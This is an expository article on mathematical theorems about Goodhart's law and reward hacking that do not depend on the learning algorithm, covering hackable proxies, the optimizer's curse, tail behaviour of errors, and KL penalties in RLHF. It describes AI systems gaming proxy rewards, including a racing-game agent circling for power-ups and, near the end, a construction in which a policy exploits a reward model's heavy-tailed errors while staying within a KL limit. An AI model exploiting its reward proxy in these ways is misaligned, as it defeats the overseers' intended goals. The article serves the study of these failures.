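# Goodhart and reward-hacking theorems that do not depend on the learning algorithm

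## What a proxy is and what it means to leave the learning algorithm out

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to something once people start choosing by it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement* profile, was an adviser at the Bank of England in the 1970s. Central banks had begun to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those used as targets had broken down worst. In a paper for a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists this paper as the first reference to the law. An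 account in Goodhart's voice, reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

Most people now know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She wrote this in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, building on Keith Hoskin's version from the year before.

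Nobody had proved anything at this stage, and it was not clear what there was to prove. The examples that people file under Goodhart's law have little in common mechanically. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course, an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillations, and universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective. The boat comes from reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward, where such failures are called reward hacking. The circuit came from simulated evolution, and the universities' decisions were made by admissions committees. Any mathematics that covers all three therefore cannot be about how a neural network learns.

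### The basic terms

Suppose a head teacher has a spare hour a week to fill and wants pupils to learn as much as possible. Learning is the true goal, and G is the amount of it that each option produces. Nobody can measure G directly, so the head teacher uses the rise in exam marks as a proxy, M. The difference between the two is the discrepancy, ξ (the Greek letter xi), so M = G + ξ. Here is a menu of five options with invented scores.

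| Option | Goal G (learning) | Proxy M (marks) | Discrepancy ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Free study | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B. Reading groups | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| C. Extra lessons | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| D. Lessons built around past papers | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| E. Memorizing model answers | 2 | 9 | +7 |

The notation comes from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). The options can be almost anything, such as research papers, strategic plans or the weights of a neural network. G may be unavailable because it takes too long to compute, nobody can write it down, or nobody knows it. In one example, G is a model's accuracy on new data and M is its accuracy on the training sample, so overfitting (doing well on the training sample and badly elsewhere) is a case of Goodhart's law.

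The correlation between a proxy and a goal depends on how common each option is. The reference distribution describes how often each option occurs before anybody optimizes. If the five uses of the spare hour are equally common among schools, the correlation between marks and learning is weak, at 0.23. If only 4% of schools have pupils memorize model answers, and 24% choose each of the other four options, the correlation is 0.66, even though every score in the table is the same. A head teacher who surveyed the second set of schools would have decent evidence for trusting exam marks, but could still choose option E.

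When the options are ways of behaving over time, the standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a starting point, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For example, a watering robot in a greenhouse stands beside either the roses or the beans (two states), and it can water or roll to the other bed (two actions). It starts at the roses. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, say 3 for watering the roses, 4 for watering the beans and 0 for rolling.

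A policy is a rule that fixes what the robot does in each state, possibly with some randomness. One policy is to water wherever it stands. Another is to roll away from the roses and then water the beans for ever. Visit counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. With a discount factor of one half, the first policy waters the roses 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times. The second rolls once, at full weight, and then waters the beans ½ + ¼ + … = 1 time. The expected total reward of a policy π is every visit count times the matching reward, added up:

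$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here s ranges over states and a over actions, R is the reward, and F is the visit count. Staying with the roses earns 3 × 2 = 6, and moving to the beans earns 0 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 4. A policy's value is linear in its visit counts, however complicated the policy is, and much of what Skalse and colleagues prove depends on this.

If a careless designer rewards the robot only for the beans, the roses policy earns 0 under this proxy reward and the beans policy still earns 4, so their order reverses. In terms of the school example, the policies are the options, expected true reward is G, and expected proxy reward is M.

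Proxies can fail for different reasons. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, from 2017, separated four, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, worked them out further:

- Regressional Goodhart: choosing a high proxy value also chooses favourable error, so the true value is lower than the proxy suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart: a relation between proxy and goal that holds among ordinary options fails among extreme ones.
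- Causal Goodhart: someone raises the proxy by intervention and the goal does not follow, because the proxy does not cause it.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with its own aims responds to the use of the proxy and breaks its link to the goal.

### Three stand-ins for the algorithm

An algorithm-independent result is a theorem whose statement names no learning or search method. A theorem about optimization must still describe what optimization leads to, so it must include a substitute for the missing algorithm. Three substitutes recur, and the school menu example can illustrate all three.

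In a reversed pair of policies, one scores higher than the other on the proxy but lower on the true goal. Skalse and colleagues call the proxy and true reward functions hackable if any such pair exists. They treat optimization as any search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, and they assume nothing about the path it takes. The school menu contains ten pairs of options, and four of them are reversed (B with E, C with D, C with E, and D with E). A school that went from extra lessons to past papers would gain two marks and lose a point of learning. The definition doesn't address whether any school would make that move. Reinforcement learning often settles on policies well short of the best, and sometimes it jumps without warning to a much better-scoring policy, so Skalse and colleagues were unwilling either to assume that a system finds the optimum or to rule it out. The resulting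 test is strict, because a proxy fails it on a single reversed pair, however small the loss.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a threshold instead. They discard every option whose proxy score falls below some level, examine the goal among the rest, weighted as in the reference distribution, and then raise the level. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, do the same, conditioning on M > m and letting m grow. On the school menu, with all options equally common, average learning starts at 3.6. It rises to 4.25 when A drops out and to 4.33 when B goes too, then falls to 3.5 with only D and E left and to 2 with E alone. So selecting on exam marks helps at first but eventually hurts. Unlike reversed pairs, these figures depend on the reference distribution. If E is as rare as in the second set of schools above, the average among D and E is about 4.6 instead of 3.5.

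The remaining option is to assume the result of optimization without modeling how the agent reaches it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) treats the robot as a black box that may take any continuous path through the feasible states of the world. It assumes only that the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value, and calls this complete optimization. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the agent executes the policy with the highest expected proxy reward in the true environment. This is the argmax assumption. Under it, the agent picks E from the menu, and pupils learn 2, which is a third of what they would have learned from extra lessons and less than they would have learned on average from a random choice. How rare E is makes no difference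 here, as long as it is possible.

These stand-ins can lead to different conclusions about the same proxy. If E is removed from the menu, C and D still form a reversed pair, so marks and learning are still hackable. Yet a perfect maximizer of marks now picks D, where learning is 5, compared with an average of 4 for the remaining options. A hackability theorem therefore shows that some change that improves the proxy would do harm, but not that a strong optimizer ends up worse off than an idle one.

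### What "algorithm-independent" leaves in

Such theorems are appealing because they might still apply after the current technology is replaced. A proof about gradient descent on neural networks (the step-by-step adjustment by which most current systems learn) would not cover a capable system built another way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the harmful form of Goodhart's law may apply to "essentially any algorithm (even without machine learning!)" that changes the environment it works in. A safety method can also look effective in one experiment and fail under harder conditions. Marklund and colleagues hope that a clear statement of the mechanism of failure will help people find remedies that still work for systems far more capable than humans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes, in general terms, the worry that optimization magnifies small differences between what people ask for and what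 they want. If that is true of optimization in general, better engineering of the learning process will not remove the problem.

The paper by Skalse and colleagues is about policies and rewards in a Markov decision process, which is a kind of problem rather than a learning algorithm. Its definition of a hackable pair applies just as well to policies found by evolution or written by hand. Majka and El-Mhamdi, who sort earlier work by learning paradigm, put the paper under reinforcement learning, apart from the "paradigm-agnostic" work. That is a fair description of the setting, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the definition depends on the learning algorithm.

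The more serious mistake is to conclude that a theorem that assumes nothing about the algorithm assumes nothing at all. If the exam board starts setting a new kind of paper every year, past papers and model answers become useless, and D and E disappear from the full menu. No reversed pair is left. Average learning rises each time the threshold is tightened, from 3.67 to 5 to 6. The option with the highest marks is C, which is also the best for learning. The head teacher chooses exactly as before, but the change in the exam changes the answer under all three stand-ins.

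The published theorems make similar assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that resources are limited, so that increasing one valued attribute eventually reduces another. They also assume that the human always prefers more of every attribute and that the proxy ignores at least one attribute completely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results depend almost entirely on how often very large discrepancies occur, and most of their theorems require the discrepancy to be statistically independent of the goal. Marklund and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on outcomes and that the agent knows its environment. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. Whether a proxy is hackable depends heavily on the range of available policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorems of Skalse and colleagues and corrects one of them. Under the restated theorems,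 every proxy that differs from the goal in an interesting way is hackable on sufficiently large sets of policies, but on finite sets, under a mild condition, an unhackable one always exists.

The theorems' assumptions can still depend on the learning algorithm. The argmax assumption names no method, but it makes the strong assumption that the method finds the option with the highest proxy score. The threshold model assumes that options above the threshold appear in their original proportions. This holds for someone who samples at random and discards the low scorers, but it may not hold for a school that starts at A and changes its timetable a little each year, since the school may well reach D and never think of E. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the reference distribution may consist of neural networks after some 100,000 steps of gradient descent, in which case the learning algorithm has already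 shaped the options, and how often each occurs, before the theorem is applied.

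## Regressional Goodhart: choosing by a noisy measure

Even a measure with no systematic error can mislead someone who picks the top scorer. Suppose 100 schools each try a different teaching method for a year, and the education authority plans to adopt the method whose students get the highest marks. As before, G is learning and M is marks, but the discrepancy ξ is now pure luck, such as a flu outbreak or a teacher's good guess about the questions. This luck is unrelated to the method and is as likely to raise marks as to lower them. The authority will still tend to adopt a method that had good luck, because good luck helps a method reach the top.

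### How much of a high score is real

Measure G and ξ from their averages, so that both are zero for a typical option, and assume that they follow independent normal distributions (bell curves). Write ε² for the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G, and choose units in which G has variance 1. An option with score m and goal g must have a discrepancy of m − g, so among options that score m, the frequency of each g is proportional to

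$$e^{-g^2/2}\times e^{-(m-g)^2/2\varepsilon^2}$$

The first factor is small when the learning is unusual, and the second is small when the luck is unusual. As a function of g, the product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. The peak is where g = (m − g)/ε², which gives the shrinkage formula:

$$E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{m}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the correlation between proxy and goal as 1/√(1 + ε²). Its square, 1/(1 + ε²), is the fraction of the score that reflects the goal, and the rest is error. With a correlation of 0.9, about 81% of an option's lead over the average is real.

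Now let learning and luck vary equally, so that ε² = 1 and half of any lead is luck. Marks then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. In 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, the average gap between the highest and the lowest is 5.015, according to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, so the highest is on average 2.51 above the mean. The winning method therefore scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55, of which 1.77 is learning and 1.77 is luck. The same calculation works for shorter lists:

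| Methods tried | Winner's marks (M) | Winner's learning (G) | Winner's luck (ξ) | Most learning on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

A longer list improves the authority's choice even though it makes the forecast worse. The last column shows what the authority would gain with a perfect measure, so noise reduces its gain by about 29%.

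### The optimizer's curse

The formula needs a reference distribution, here the normal spread of learning across methods, but a related result does not. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the study, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

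In their simplest case, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It is 1.54 with ten options and about 2 with thirty. The choice itself isn't bad, since all the options are equally good. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is the estimate of how much the decision is worth.

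The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper overstated how quickly this happens. For three options one standard deviation apart, it put the expected disappointment at 0.22. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised this to 0.54, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The correction doesn't change the figure of 0.85 for equal options.

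Selection overestimates the winner less when the options share their errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is half a unit too high on average. If the errors always match, the average overestimate is zero, because an error that raises both estimates equally doesn't affect which option is chosen.

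The general proof takes one line. Let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best:

$$M_c-G_c\;\ge\;M_c-G_b\;\ge\;M_b-G_b$$

The first step holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second because c has at least as high an estimate as b. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased and which option is truly best does not depend on chance. The average disappointment on the left therefore cannot be negative. The proof doesn't require normal errors, independent errors or equally noisy estimates.

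The optimizer's curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auction theory. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids an unbiased guess at its value. The highest bidder has probably guessed too high and will regret winning. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, distinguishes the winner's curse, in which many bidders each value one item, from the optimizer's curse, in which one agent values many options, perhaps without listing them.

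### What the search may and may not do

Neither argument assumes a particular way of finding the high-scoring option. The shrinkage formula applies to the best of 100 methods, to the first method that passes some mark, and to a method that an official happens to come across, as long as the choice depends on nothing about a method except its marks. The formula would fail if an authority also favoured schools with lenient examiners, because the authority would then be selecting directly on luck.

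Arbital's entry argues that gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves in the direction that most improves the score, also selects for upward errors, even though it never compares a list of options. That seems right, but the exact split need not carry over, because the shrinkage formula, like the threshold model, assumes that options occur in their reference proportions. If luck varies sharply between similar methods while learning varies slowly, a search that makes small changes will gain marks mostly through luck, and more than half of its final lead may be error.

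The optimizer's curse avoids this difficulty by assuming that the search ends on the option with the highest score. The proof also works under a slightly weaker assumption, that the search always ends on an option that scores at least as high as the option with the highest true value.

### Why the effect is mild

Under the shrinkage formula, the expected goal rises in proportion to the score, so the option with the highest score is still the best choice, even though it is expected to fall furthest short of its score. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant calls the regressional effect by far the most benign of the four Goodhart effects, and also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy is not exactly the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's terms, the normal model is a case of benign Goodhart. The benign outcome depends on the model, since heavy-tailed error or a limit on which options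 are feasible can make strong selection useless or harmful.

It also depends on every option being measured equally well. In an example from Arbital's entry, five actions are worth $10 each and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2, while five others lose $20 each and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but choosing the highest one picks a losing action about nine times in ten, for an average result of about −$17. Picking at random would average −$5. The error is no longer independent of the goal, because the bad options also have the noisier estimates.

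### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates before choosing. The analyst specifies a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before the study, and a second distribution for how the estimates scatter around the true values. Bayes' rule combines these with the observed estimates to give a revised expected value for each option, and the analyst picks the highest. In the teaching-methods example, this halves every score. The forecast becomes accurate, but the ranking doesn't change, so neither does the choice. *Embedded Agency* notes that this remedy still has only the information in the proxy to work with.

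If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking them can change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that recommends the Bayesian remedy, imagines ten boxes of coins. One has a reliable label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels include the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Anyone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the reliable box holds. The variance of the nine noisy labels is about 72, and the dice account for 66.5 of it, so only about 7% of a label's distance from their average of 48.6 is likely to be real. Shrinking the top label accordingly gives an estimate of 49.4, just below the reliable 50.

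The commenter's boxes have a known amount of noise, which is rare for real options. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the probability distributions come from. If the authority believed that luck had a quarter of the variance of learning, when the two were equal, it would expect the best of 100 methods to deliver 2.84 but would get 1.77. Arbital's entry adds that a wide search will tend to find and magnify any flaws in the prior. *Embedded Agency* raises the more practical problem that the Bayesian estimate often takes too much computation.

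Abram Demski once argued that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Bayesian reasoning's guarantee against predictable disappointment assumes a correct prior. Someone with a wrong prior can keep being disappointed, even while updating on the evidence. Demski thinks calibration does better. A calibrated forecaster's estimates have no pattern of error that someone could use to correct them up or down, and a forecaster can learn calibration from past errors. But past errors are little help in calibrating estimates for scores that have rarely occurred, and hard optimization tends to produce such scores.

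Garrabrant's other suggestion is to use a second measure whose error is independent of the first measure's error. The authority could pick the winner on this year's marks and then run the same method for another year. The new luck averages zero, so the second year's marks should be around 1.77, and the authority needs no prior to get this estimate. Machine learning researchers do the same when they set aside part of their data for testing.

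The authority could instead average two years of marks for all 100 methods before choosing. That halves the variance of the luck and raises the winner's expected learning from 1.77 to 2.05, but the winner's average mark is then about 3.07, which again overstates its learning. A measure used to make the choice can't also give an unbiased estimate of the result. The errors must also be independent from year to year. If drilling past papers inflates a method's marks, it will inflate them just as much the second year.

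### Whether this is Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional case fits neither of the usual wordings of Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if taller players are better on average at every height, choosing by height does not make it a worse guide, and no regularity collapses. The case then shows only that people cannot perfectly optimize what they cannot perfectly measure, which the paper calls obvious. Because a definition that included this would be very broad, the paper would reserve the term for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

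Garrabrant and Manheim concede part of this. *Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies the adversarial effect as the main mechanism behind the original law, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match what was originally discussed. The regressional case also entered the list under another name, "Goodhart's curse", which is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Garrabrant made it the first level of the curse in an earlier version, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, where it belonged by definition. Manheim replied to the critic that the joint paper had admitted or addressed many of these points, and that it drew a clearer connection to the way highly correlated quantities diverge at their extremes, which the critic had allowed might be surprising enough to count.

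Strathern's wording is easier to defend than Goodhart's. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between marks and learning is 0.71 across all methods, 0.30 among the top 1% by marks, and 0.19 among the top one in a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal distributions it goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. So marks become a poor guide to which of the finalists is best. But the relation the authority relies on never changes, since each extra mark goes with half a unit more learning on average at every level. Average learning rises from 1.88 in the top 1% to 3.5 in the top one in a million. The critic knows that correlations fall this way when the range narrows, and doubts that Garrabrant meant this.

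The critic is right about the history of the word. The best reason to keep the regressional case in the theory is that it shows what noise alone would do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it this way. Its experiments optimized AI systems against a learned proxy for a known "gold" reward. The gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy kept rising. Independent normal error cannot produce that fall, so the cause was either noise with a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect.

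## When stronger selection lowers the true goal: the role of tails and dependence

Random error can produce such a fall if very large errors are common enough. The tail of a quantity is the chance that it exceeds x, for large x. A tail is heavy if, for every t > 0, it eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx), and light otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Log-normal distributions have heavy tails, as do power laws, whose density falls as a fixed power of x. A standard normal error is more than 10¹⁶ times as likely to exceed 5 as to exceed 10, but an error with a tail of x⁻³ is only eight times as likely.

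Suppose two independent quantities add up to 10. If both are standard normal, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times likelier than 10 and 0, so a high sum usually comes from two fairly high parts. If both have density e⁻ˣ, every split is equally likely. If both have densities proportional to x⁻⁴ from 1 upwards, 9 and 1 is about 60 times likelier than 5 and 5, so a high sum usually comes from one extreme value. When only one of the two has a heavy tail, the extreme value almost always comes from that one, because the other rarely produces extreme values. For example, if a school's marks are the sum of learning and luck, and only luck has a heavy tail, then extremely high marks are almost certainly due mostly to luck.

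Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this for the threshold model in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and that the goal's tail is lighter by a wide enough margin. Then, as the threshold rises, the expected goal of the options that pass returns to the average over all options. The proof sorts the passing options by their goal value. Very bad options are rare and need an even larger discrepancy than the rest to pass. Extremely good options are rarer than extreme discrepancies. Options that pass with a moderately high goal value and a moderately large discrepancy are also rare, because one extreme value is more likely than two moderate ones. That leaves options with ordinary goal values. They all need such a large discrepancy that the better ones, which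 need slightly less, are barely more likely to pass.

### Three kinds of error with the same correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems show that the effect of stronger selection depends heavily on the type of error. Let the goal be uniform between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, and let the error be independent of it. As before, ε² is the error's variance divided by the goal's, and the correlation is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

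Take exponential error first, with density λe^(−λx). Its variance is 1/λ², so ε² = 12/λ² and λ = √12/ε. El-Mhamdi and Hoang print λ = 1/(ε√12), which makes the typical error twelve times too large, so the result needs a fresh derivation. An option with goal g passes the threshold m if its error exceeds m − g. For m ≥ 1, the chance of this is e^(−λm) × e^(λg). The first factor is the same for every option and cancels from the average:

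$$E[G\mid M\ge m]=\frac{\int_0^1 g\,e^{\lambda g}\,dg}{\int_0^1 e^{\lambda g}\,dg}=\frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda}}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\approx 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{12}}$$

The approximation holds for small ε. The threshold no longer appears in the expression, because raising it beyond m = 1 removes good and bad options in the same proportion and the expected goal stays constant. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, ε is 0.48 and λ is 7.15. The expected goal then reaches a plateau of 0.86 once the threshold leaves only 14% of the options. The printed rate would put the plateau at 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from a random choice, but it implies so much error that the correlation would be only 0.17 instead of 0.9. On the plateau, proxy and goal are uncorrelated among the selected options, because an option that passes exceeds the threshold by 1/λ on average, whatever its goal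 value.

For a normal goal with normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula for the slowly fading correlation among the top fraction α is roughly

$$\rho_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}}$$

By their estimate, the proxy remains informative until α falls to about e^(−1/(2ε²)), which is the top one in 50 billion for ρ = 0.99. If the goal is uniform instead and the error is normal, the expected goal approaches its maximum of 1 as selection gets stronger.

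Power-law error has a density proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum, and β must exceed 3 for the correlation to exist. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, for such error, the correlation among the selected options eventually turns negative. A power-law error larger than x exceeds it by x/(β − 2) on average, so options that need a larger error to pass also overshoot by more. Bad options need the largest errors, so those that do pass tend to get the highest scores.

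Meanwhile, the expected goal falls back towards 0.5. The integral is easiest at β = 4, although the theorem excludes that case for technical reasons. The chance of passing is then proportional to (m − g)⁻³. The best options are eight times as likely as the worst to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.4 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10, and 1.03 times as likely for 100. Once the threshold is high enough that even the best options need more than the minimum error, the expected goal is m/(2m − 1), which is 0.67 at m = 2 and 0.53 at m = 10.

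The table gives the expected goal under each kind of error, with a uniform goal and a correlation of 0.9 in every column.

| Options selected | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 48% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Top one in a million | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

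The three proxies are hard to tell apart by measuring the correlation or trying mild selection. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for bounded goals and independent errors. A high score can come from a better option or a larger error, and the result depends on the proportional rate at which errors become rarer as they get larger. For normal error, this rate grows without limit as scores rise, so the expected goal approaches its maximum. For exponential error, the rate is constant and the expected goal levels off. For heavy-tailed error, the rate falls to zero and the expected goal returns to its average.

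El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb that the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1), which equals ε. For ρ = 0.9 they give 49% (48% is closer), and for ρ = 0.99 they give 14%. Under this rule, safely selecting the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. Few real measures could meet this standard, but the rule doesn't hold in general. With normal error, no fraction is too small, and with exponential error, further selection is useless but harmless. Even in the power-law column, the expected goal peaks at 0.89 when about 12% of the options remain, and it stays above its value at 48% until fewer than 1% remain. Part of the gap between the rule and these results comes from another misplaced √12, in the scale of the power-law error.

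The goal's tail matters too. If both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options tends to 1, so the proxy improves as selection gets stronger. If the error has the heavier tail, the harm can appear only under very strong selection. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with ε = 1/256, it appears when selecting around the top one in four million options.

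For log-normal error they have only numerical results, in which the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it must be temporary, because log-normal error is heavy-tailed and so the goal eventually returns to 0.5.

Heavy tails also change how measures should be combined. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average of several measures is as heavy-tailed as the worst of them, so they suggest borrowing from robust statistics. A simple robust method is to take the median of three measures. One extreme error is enough to make the average extreme, but the median becomes extreme only when two errors are extreme at once, so a tail of x⁻³ becomes about 3x⁻⁶.

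### When the error depends on the goal

When error is independent of the goal, heavy tails can make selection useless, but in these examples the expected goal is no lower than under random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem drops independence, and the expected goal can then fall without limit. In their construction, all goals are zero or negative, and worse values are exponentially rarer. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value g, so checking means and variances would not reveal the problem. But worse options have heavier-tailed error. Its density falls as the power 4 + 1/(1 − g), which is 5 for the best options, 4.1 at g = −9, and close to 4 for the very worst. A goal of −9 is about 8,000 times rarer than a goal of 0, but its chance of producing an error above m, relative to that of a goal of 0, grows roughly as m^0.9. A high enough threshold outweighs any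 such rarity, so selection moves towards worse and worse options.

Dependence between the error and the true goal can make stronger selection lower the goal even without heavy tails. Gui and colleagues consider error that is normal at every goal value but has a larger spread σ at some values than at others. For a very high score m, the exponent in the normal density is about −m²/2σ². A larger spread therefore changes the exponent in proportion to m², while a higher goal value changes it only in proportion to m. Strong selection ends up at the goal value with the most variable error. If that value is bad, the result is worse than a random choice, as in Arbital's example of bad actions with noisy estimates. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, this kind of proxy could fail even with a rank accuracy of 0.83.

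Kwa and colleagues give a similar example. The goal is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 for options with goals between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Very high scores come almost entirely from these mediocre options, because only they have any error. They say that the expected goal tends to 0, but the correct limit is 1, because the mediocre options most likely to score very high are those with goals near 1. The example still works, since the expected goal under strong selection approaches only 1 even though the goal has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed and unbiased everywhere.

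Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze two dependent cases in detail. In the first, the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For high thresholds,

$$E[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope is 0.8 if c = 0. It falls to 0.71 if c = 0.25 and rises to 1 if c = −0.25, because a good option then has to offset a discrepancy that tends to count against it. The correlation among the selected options still approaches zero, so the case is benign.

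Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy (a > b). Without this assumption, c could be below −a, which would make the slope negative. But a + c is also the covariance of proxy and goal, so such a proxy would be negatively correlated with the goal even before selection. Under joint normality, stronger selection never turns a positive correlation between proxy and goal negative. The paper's summary table goes further and lists light-tailed goals with light-tailed discrepancies as benign without assuming independence. The examples with uneven spread contradict this.

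Their second case is a construction in which the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the discrepancy tends to be large when the goal is small. Over all options, the discrepancy follows a power law with exponent b. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that

$$E[G\mid M>m]\approx\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

where η is the smallest possible discrepancy. The expected goal falls to zero, its minimum. It also falls faster when b is larger, which means that the lighter tail does more damage. With η = 1 and m = 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5.

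This surprising result depends on comparing the two cases at the same threshold. The fraction of options that pass is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so a threshold of 10 selects the top 1% in one case and the top 0.01% in the other. If the selected fraction is the same, the tails make no difference, and the top 1% has an expected goal of about 0.01 for any b. The expected goal collapses because of how the discrepancy depends on the goal, while the weight of the tail only determines which threshold corresponds to which fraction.

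The two papers also define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when the correlation among the selected options turns negative and further selection lowers the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which applies the theory to general-purpose AI, uses their definition. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the law strong only when the expected goal falls to its minimum. The case of a uniform goal with power-law error is therefore strong by the first definition but weak by the second, because the goal falls from 0.89 to 0.5, not to 0. The first definition is more practical because someone deciding whether to select harder needs to know whether the goal will fall.

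### A penalty for moving away from the starting point

Kwa and colleagues' main theorem concerns a common safeguard in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, and then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model has errors, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually a multiple β of the KL divergence, which for a new distribution P and an original distribution Q is

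$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the original model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. So a model that stays close to the original may still find the reward model's worst errors, which the KL limit is meant to prevent.

The construction moves a little probability far into the proxy's upper tail. Suppose the proxy exceeds t with probability t⁻³. Raising the probability of exceeding 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 increases the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.02. Raising the probability of exceeding a million to 10⁻⁵ instead gives at least the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the tail were e^(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

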